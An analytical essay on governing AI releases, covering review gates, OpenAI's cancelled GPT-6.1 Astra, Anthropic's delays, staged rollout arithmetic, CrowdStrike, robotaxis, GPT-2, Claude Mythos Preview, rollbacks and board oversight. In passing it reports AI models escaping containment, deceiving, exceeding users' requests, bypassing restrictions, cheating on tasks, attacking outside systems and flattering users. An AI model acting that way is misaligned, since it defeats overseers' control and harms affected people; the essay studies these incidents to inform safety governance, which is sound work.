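Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the test used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that any OpenAI model was involved. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but said the board had approved the test later.

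OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the missed approval by chance. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, an employee asked one of the independent directors about it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

Nobody asked the safety board for a decision, so better wording of its powers would not have helped. The gate worked only if the people launching the product remembered or chose to use it. A company can make such a gate much harder to avoid by building it into its software, so that its servers block outside access to a new model until the approval is on file. The control also has to cover partners that run the model on their own machines, as Microsoft did.

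### OpenAI's pause and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made its most visible decisions to hold back in the late summer of 2026. In August it had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described work on more secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' reasoning. By Constantin's account, the monitoring added an overhead of about 20% in computing power. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold, the first time it had given a model that rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

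OpenAI paused training later that month, but only after an internal model had escaped. Pausing after an escape is less of a success than pausing early enough to prevent it, but it still stops the next model from becoming stronger while the old controls are in place.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. It also gives Jain's explanation that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability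 against unauthorised behaviour. The decision was difficult partly because customers want an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, but the same persistence can lead it to bypass restrictions that are there for good reason.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o model despite doubts about its behaviour. In September 2026 it refused to release GPT-6.1 because of deception, which it had by then listed among its grounds for blocking a launch. The evidence differed in the two cases, as GPT-6.1 had done badly on formal alignment tests, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only an impression to report.

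The cancellation applied only to GPT-6.1. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on sale, although the UK AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, while working on the faults that had stopped its release. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by the middle of November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compared it with Anthropic's newest model. In safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, it cheated in 0.8% of runs, less than any other model (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, December 2026). Cheating on tasks was only part of what worried OpenAI about GPT-6.1, but the result suggests that a delay of a few weeks gave the company time to make real improvements.

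### Anthropic's three delays

Anthropic had paused some training before its announcement of 30 November 2026. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported that pause on 1 September and noted that the company had said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed. Rojas reported all three decisions covered by the November announcement.

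| Decision | What Anthropic held back | What has to improve first |
|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The next model's first phase of training, moved from November to January at the earliest | Protection of the weights against theft, and the quality of alignment |
| Paused general release | The public launch of new frontier models | Programs that detect misuse |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's staff | Testing, monitoring and internal controls |

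Each decision has its own condition, so one restriction can end while another continues. For example, better programs for detecting misuse would allow a public launch but would not stop a spy from stealing the next model's weights.

Smaller research projects continued during the pretraining delay, and Amodei admitted that they would let Anthropic make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves are better evidence that the delay is serious than the date alone, because they slow work on new capabilities and add to the work the delay is meant to allow.

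Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, and has given no launch date for the model whose training it postponed. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. This is cautious because it puts the burden of proof on going ahead, but Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied. Its policy requires none of the three measures, so its leaders were free to act before anything had gone wrong, but they could also resume too early.

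### Whether a company should decide at all

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises OpenAI's decision but objects to OpenAI being the one to make it. Companies gain by having the best model on the market, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic after the cancellation. Competitors further behind have even more reason to ignore a safety problem. Jackson also thinks OpenAI has earned little trust, because its agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations and the company apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that the agents had got into government medical data.

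These companies' decisions to hold back, though they involved some sacrifice, are weak evidence of what a company would do if it were running out of money or a year behind its rivals. There were only a few such decisions, all made within three months while journalists and politicians were watching closely. Companies also announce the launches they cancel more readily than the doubts they overrule, so the public record probably makes the review gates look more effective than they are.

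A stronger reply is that only the company can make some of these decisions. OpenAI's staff found GPT-6.1's faults before its release, and Anthropic limited the use of a model that the public could not yet buy. A regulator that saw only finished products would have missed the second case. This is a reason to keep the company's gate, but not to rely on it alone. An outside body could have the power to block a release that the company has approved, but not to order one that the company has refused. Amodei himself wants legislation that blocks the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up, and has suggested that a federal centre could judge when a pause is necessary, according to Johnson.

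### What deadlines do to reviewers

A reviewer with the power to refuse a product may still approve it without enough scrutiny when time is short. The best evidence comes from the FDA, which has worked to deadlines since a 1992 law let drug companies pay for faster reviews.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the US Food and Drug Administration's approvals clustered in the weeks before its review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

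Few drugs are ever withdrawn for safety reasons, so the estimated odds ratio of 5.5 for withdrawals is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the deadline drugs were too, but the confidence interval would put the share anywhere from under 3% to 36%.

Haste may not be the cause, because reviewers settle the easy applications early and the drugs still under review near the deadline may be the riskier ones. However, the comparison group included drugs that the agency approved after the deadline, and many of those were presumably difficult cases too. In a letter to the journal, FDA staff also disputed some of the data. A larger study by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before a deadline.

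In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found that drug approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, though none of these dates had legal force. Drugs approved at those times had significantly more reports of hospital stays, life-threatening reactions and deaths, especially if they had been reviewed fastest. The researchers think officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates. Companies might instead time their applications to get an answer by the end of the year, and drugs that more people take will have more reports of harm whatever their quality. But the surges follow each country's own holidays, which is hard to explain by differences between the drugs.

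Neither study shows that regulators should abolish deadlines, since Philipson estimates that faster review helped patients far more than it harmed them. These findings suggest that a deadline should speed up the work without deciding the result. When time runs out, a reviewer should be able to say that the evidence is still inadequate, and that answer should count as a refusal.

AI companies set their own launch dates, often to coincide with an event or to get ahead of a competitor. Before GPT-4o launched in May 2024, OpenAI's safety testers had about a week to test it, and one person told The Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. The company has also resisted pressure to launch, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its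 annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful to it.

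## Releasing in stages and pulling back

Staged release turns one launch into several smaller go/no-go decisions, and the company makes each of them with evidence it lacked the last time.

### From staff to the public

An AI model can go through up to six stages of release: internal use, selected testers, vetted customers, limited public access, general access and open weights. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar order. Developers start with small groups of outside users or research partners under strict monitoring, then add verified commercial customers, researchers and finally the public.

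The developer's own staff use the model all day on real projects, so they soon notice odd behaviour. But they are few, they know how the model usually behaves, and hardly any of them want to misuse it. Selected testers attack the safeguards on purpose and show how long these hold against an expert. Vetted customers show how well the model works with old software, messy data and employees who haven't read the instructions. Limited public access is the first stage to include users nobody selected, some of them vulnerable or malicious. General access reveals rare faults and effects on whole professions or schools. After publishing the weights, a developer learns only what other people choose to report.

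Before each step, the company should write down its size, its duration, the signals staff will watch, and the conditions for widening and withdrawal. After a launch, people who have worked on it for months will tend to read a doubtful result as a good one. Here is an invented plan for a general-purpose model:

| Step | Size and duration | Signals | Widen if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 200 staff, 3 weeks | Attempts to get round restrictions | Staff can explain every serious incident | The model defeats a security control |
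| Selected testers | 40 specialists, 4 weeks | Hours needed to break the safeguards | No general method works after 1,000 hours | A method works and staff cannot block it |
| Vetted customers | 50 organisations, 6 weeks | Faults in real work, stolen accounts | Engineers have fixed all serious faults | An outsider gets in |
| Limited public access | 700,000 uses, at least 2 weeks | Complaints, and a random sample of conversations | Serious faults stay below 1 in 100,000 uses | One person comes to grave harm |
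| General access | Everyone, no end date | Trends over months, new kinds of misuse | A separate review approves open weights | Serious faults exceed the limit for a day |
| Open weights | Anyone, permanently | Published research, reports from victims | Nothing left to widen | Impossible |

The company shouldn't widen access just because a stage's scheduled time has ended, since expanding automatically only makes the launch slower. Withdrawing access should also be easier than widening it. Staff can pause a trial on a suspicion and investigate afterwards, but they need positive evidence before letting in a million more people.

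### How many uses a stage needs

Suppose a fault harms someone in a fraction *p* of uses, and a stage consists of *N* independent uses. The chance of seeing at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

In a release stage with 700,000 uses, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses should appear about seven times, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 99.9%. That chance drops to 50% for a fault that occurs once in a million uses, and to about 7% for one that occurs once in 10 million. A popular chatbot might have 100 million uses a day, so a one-in-10-million fault, which the stage would probably miss, could occur ten times on the first day of general access.

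For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs with probability *p* on each use, a stage needs about 3/*p* uses. This rearranges the 3/*n* upper bound on the fault rate after *n* clean tests. Finding the 1-in-10-million fault would therefore take about 30 million uses.

This is a reason to make each stage several times larger than the last. A stage of 700,000 uses would expose about seven people to the 1-in-100,000 fault. Once engineers fixed it, a stage of 7 million would expose about seven people to any 1-in-a-million fault. If the company had gone straight to 70 million uses, the first fault alone would have affected about 700 people.

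The calculation also shows when not to rely on stages. A stage with a good chance of revealing a fault will, on average, harm several people. That is tolerable if the harm is a wrong invoice. If the harm is a death, the company needs to find the fault some other way. The same applies if the harm is an epidemic, since even one case can spread.

### An update sent to every machine at once

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a small configuration file meant to collect information about possible new attack methods, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike replaced it within 78 minutes, but by then the file had disabled 8.5 million devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content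 Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) lists airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare among the sectors still affected days later.

The immediate cause was that the file used 21 input fields but the program on the customer's machine supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have read. A checking tool should have stopped the file, but it had a bug. CrowdStrike (2024) explained that it had trusted this tool, the tests it ran in March on that type of update, and the success of earlier updates, including three in April.

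A fault that crashes nearly every machine has a *p* close to 1, so a trial on ten machines would have been enough to find it. Engineers call such a trial a canary deployment, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program gradually and let customers stay a version behind, but it sent these smaller files to everybody at once because they were routine and urgent. A customer without the latest file may be open to a new attack, but an hour's trial on a thousand machines would have reduced protection very little.

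After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to send content configuration updates to a canary group first and then to larger and larger groups, with closer monitoring, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported. By early August it had added the extra deployment steps, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

AI companies can make the same mistake if they use staged release only for new models. In July 2025 xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok on the social network X, and Grok posted praise of Hitler. The change was live for about 16 hours. It did not involve a new model, so a rule that applied only to new models would not have covered it.

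### Harms that a stage can miss

CrowdStrike's fault was immediate and obvious. The stage-sizing formula works for such faults because it assumes that harm appears during the stage, somebody notices it, and its rate stays the same afterwards.

A short stage will miss harms that develop slowly. If people become dependent on a chatbot after six months of daily use, a two-week stage will contain no cases, whether the chatbot is used 700,000 times or 700 million. To detect such harms, the company would have to keep a smaller group on the new model for longer and compare that group with similar people who don't have it. Even a long trial would end too early to detect some harms, such as pupils never learning to write an essay.

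The second assumption fails when harms are hidden. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 uses, but only one victim in 50 connects the illness with the advice and complains. The stage of 700,000 uses still produces about seven cases, but the company has only about a 13% chance of receiving any complaints. It could catch more cases by having doctors read a random sample of medical conversations. OpenAI had a related problem with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The update was too flattering, but users in the trial tended to like the flattery.

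The third assumption fails when some users are attackers. Attackers can wait until general access, when there are more victims and less scrutiny. One person who finds a way round the safeguards can also share it with thousands of others, so a fault that nobody triggered in 700,000 ordinary uses may then occur every minute. Vetted customers' use of the product is especially poor evidence of what attackers will do, because the company chose those customers for their good intentions.

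Even for ordinary faults, a company learns less from 700,000 uses by a thousand enthusiasts than from one use each by 700,000 people chosen at random, because the enthusiasts may all speak English, own new phones and forgive mistakes.

### Self-driving cars in California

California has regulated the staged release of self-driving cars for longer than any AI company has run a staged release on its own. A company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test its cars with a trained driver at the wheel, another to test them without a driver, and a third to offer them to the public. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

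The agencies can also widen the conditions of use within a step. When Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, it could do so only on certain streets late at night, at up to 30 miles an hour and never in heavy rain or fog. City officials objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire engines, but in August 2023 the commission let Cruise and its competitor Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

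On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. An investigation commissioned by Cruise found that its staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

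California's steps had limited the number of Cruise cars on the road, and the DMV had the power to remove them. But the DMV received the most important evidence late because it relied on Cruise to report it. A condition for withdrawing a technology has little effect if the regulator doesn't receive the evidence needed to apply it.

Waymo expanded more slowly. It received California's first permit for driverless testing in 2018, dropped its San Francisco waiting list in June 2024 and opened to everyone in Los Angeles that November. Its employees rode on motorways without a driver for nearly two years before it offered those rides to the public in November 2025. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

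By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. According to the company's own analysis, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rarer. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so by the 3/*n* rule a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

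Some faults appeared only once the fleet was large. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that responses were slow, cars blocked the streets and Waymo suspended the service. Ten cars could have driven through the same power cut without trouble, so a small stage will not reveal this kind of fault, however long the stage lasts. A company can look for it by simulating the whole fleet during an event such as a power cut.

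### GPT-2 and the first staged release of a language model

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text it is given. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so it initially published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November (OpenAI, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* and *GPT-2 1.5B release*).

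OpenAI used the nine months to have outsiders study the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's articles out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

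OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. For example, if one article in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, about five of every six articles it flags will have been written by people.

Some researchers, including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Others thought the delay was pointless because GPT-2 was easy to copy. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had copied it. Vanya Cohen, who made an open version, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its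 fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model held back research on countermeasures, since such models are the best tools for spotting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, saw little use in the delay but thought it might set a useful precedent.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. That result is equally consistent with the precaution having worked and with the model having been harmless. It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI was seeking publicity, as critics charged, because the announcement brought it attention whatever its motives were. But if it had wanted only publicity, it would have had little reason to give four universities and institutes the full model and publish what they found.

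A more serious weakness of the design was that OpenAI released the weights of a larger model to everyone at each stage. If the 774-million-parameter version had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have cancelled the next release but could not have withdrawn the weights it had already published.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write programs to exploit them. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* contrasts this specific reason with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 on general principle, because OpenAI did not know what the model might do.

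Anthropic first released the model to its own staff, on 24 February. According to its system card, the document it publishes about each major model, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems, and had never held such a review before. A day is very little time to find subtle misbehaviour, but the review did at least put a gate before internal use.

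On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work and had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. According to the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

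A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced and were still using it two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). A restricted stage protects the public only as well as the company and its partners guard their accounts, so the access controls need testing before the stage begins.

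In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) accepts that it was sensible to let the largest software makers fix their products first, but argues that about 50 companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. An attacker who understands medical devices or industrial controls could use such a model against systems that Anthropic's engineers don't know well enough to check. He also thinks a private company should not decide alone whose infrastructure gets protection first. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not a trusted partner either, thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

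Starting Project Glasswing with large firms probably protected the most people per partner, because a flaw in Windows or a popular browser affects far more people than one in a regional bank's software. It also gave those firms free use of a tool their smaller competitors could not buy. The fairest remedy is to keep the exclusive period short and widen access according to need. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the hard part was now checking and fixing them. More partners would find more flaws, but defenders don't benefit until someone fixes them.

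Anthropic's condition for general access was hard for outsiders to follow. On 2 June it wrote that general access would need highly robust safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and told reporters that its safeguards were now robust enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the Preview's successor, but sends risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak and that the safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions.

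The two statements may be compatible. In the first, Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and at the launch it admitted that Fable 5 would turn away some legitimate work. It may have decided to settle for strong. But it had published no figure that the safeguards had to reach, so nobody outside could tell whether they had met the original condition or whether the company had relaxed it. (Fable 5 was off the market again within days, on the orders of the US government, and returned in July.)

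Anthropic has kept the less restricted model for vetted users and made it easier to become one. Since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply with a photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
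- **Red Team Access** allows authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, for up to 75 approved users. Applicants need background checks and proof of experience.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Most members must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and Anthropic can restrict or withdraw any member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The lowest access level addresses much of Schneier's complaint, since independent researchers can now join. However, that level opened six months after the large firms got the model, and Anthropic still sets the rules alone.

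### What a rollback needs

A company that wants to be able to withdraw a new version has to prepare before the launch. It needs to keep the older version in working order, with enough chips to serve everyone who will return to it. A named person who can order the withdrawal without calling a meeting needs to be on duty at all hours. The company also needs a way to reach users. If a hospital's software changes overnight, for example, the supplier should tell the hospital before its doctors notice.

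An institution should also rehearse withdrawing a release. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly, but machines that crashed on startup could not stay online long enough to receive the correction. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a workaround, which in many cases required someone to go to the computer and delete the file by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update. A rehearsal on a few broken machines would have shown that the correction could reach only machines that stayed online.

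Withdrawing an AI model can interrupt its agents partway through a task. If a developer switches off a model while its agents are moving a customer's files, the customer may be left with some files in the old location and some in the new one. The developer needs a way for agents to finish or undo a task safely, and a faster way to stop them if the agents themselves are the danger.

A full withdrawal is not always necessary. The DMV had Cruise halve its fleet before it suspended the company's permits, and Anthropic sends only certain requests to an older model. Partial measures disrupt users less, so staff can take them sooner and on weaker evidence.

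Users often resist a rollback even when the new version has a fault. Businesses have adjusted their software to the new version, and people who were never harmed by the fault notice only the loss of something they liked. Users can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and some of them protested again.

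This resistance grows as a stage lasts longer and includes more people, which is Collingridge's dilemma within a single product. A company can reduce the resistance by calling the new version a trial, giving it an end date and keeping the old version available. It should also check what a rollback would bring back, since the older model may have security holes that the new one closed, and some users will have come to rely on the fix.

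### Why nobody can recall open weights

All these methods depend on hosting, which lets a developer restrict and monitor use, according to *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them on a machine with no internet connection, and the developer may never learn that the copy exists.

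Restricting who may download a model's weights does not ensure that the developer can withdraw them later. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove them from circulation. If Meta had hosted the model instead, it could have closed the offending account and continued the trial.

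Anyone with the weights can also change the model. Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on only a few dozen harmful examples was enough to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Users can also leave out the filters that run alongside a hosted model. If the developer later finds a fault and publishes a corrected version, the people most likely to misuse the old one have the least reason to update.

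Open weights let researchers examine a model's inner workings and let a hospital use it without sending patients' records to another company. No supplier can withdraw the model from a business that depends on it, but for the same reason, nobody can recall it. For a weak model, or one no more capable than those already in circulation, the extra danger may be small enough to accept.

A developer can release a model in stages, offering it first as a hosted service and publishing the weights a year later, once it has seen how people misuse the model and defenders have had time to prepare. During that year the developer will learn about common faults and some clever attacks, but not what people can do with the model after removing its safeguards, so the reviewers need to test a version without them. They also need to allow for future improvements in tools and training methods, because people will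 still be able to use the weights in ten years.

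## Making decision-makers answerable: boards, auditors and whistleblowers

In June 2026 Anthropic alone decided that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were good enough for a public launch. If that decision had been wrong, someone outside management would have needed to find out and have the authority to demand a correction. On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to make both more likely.

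### The four layers of the accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the "super intelligence" safety accord. President Trump called it morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn their promises into law.

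The accord set out four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and keep them out of systems they should not enter | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
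| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the faults | 31 December 2026 | Who can dismiss the team's head |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the work must finish |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and see that the company fixes problems | First review by 31 January 2027 | Whether it can stop a release |

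The last date is less firm than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then.

The auditor's task is also narrow. According to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Unless the auditor can also judge whether the controls are strict enough, a company with weak ones could get a clean report. The companies will set their own minimum standards, and their deadline for doing so is a month after their deadline for hiring auditors.

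The accord states no penalty for a company that breaks it. American regulators can sometimes sue a firm for deceiving customers with a false promise, but it is hard to prove that a firm has broken a promise this vague. The accord also gives nobody the power to hold back a model while the company fixes a problem. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that OpenAI's existing controls had not stopped a model from getting around the mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

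### Three lines in a bank

The accord's layers closely resemble the "three lines" model, which banks have used for decades. The Institute of Internal Auditors set out the model in a 2013 position paper. In a bank, the traders and lenders who take risks form the first line. The second line is a risk department, which sets limits for them and monitors whether they comply. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. Jonas Schuett proposed the same arrangement for AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023).

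The collapse of Barings, a British bank, in 1995 shows why trading and record-keeping should be separate jobs. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, so he could hide his losses until they exceeded £800 million.

The accord combines the work of the risk department and the internal auditors in a single team. A team that helped design a control will find it awkward to report that the control is useless, so a company would do better to split the work between two groups with different managers.

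Having all three lines did not save the banks in 2008. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether status matters by scoring the strength of risk management at more than 70 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among the five best-paid people and earned a large salary relative to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee met often.

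Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how much a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, so the officer may get credit for the board's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. Their study is still the best available evidence that the rank of the person in charge of risk matters. An AI company can apply the finding at little expense by putting the head of its internal risk team on the executive committee, paying that person like the head of product, and letting only the board dismiss them.

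### OpenAI's board and its power to dismiss

A board can have the legal power it needs and still be unable to use it effectively. In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

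The employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. A planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed if he had stayed away. The directors had also prepared badly. They gave Microsoft almost no warning and never explained their reasons in enough detail to persuade the staff. A law firm later hired by OpenAI to investigate found that the board had acted within its powers but in haste and without a full inquiry. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

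The episode is therefore poor evidence of how a board would fare if it refused to release a dangerous model. Stopping one launch provokes less resistance than dismissing a popular chief executive, and a board with test results could explain its decision better. But before they act, directors need to know who will support them. They also need their own sources of information, and these directors had few. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

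When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their power over charities to set conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own rules. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a member of that board. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

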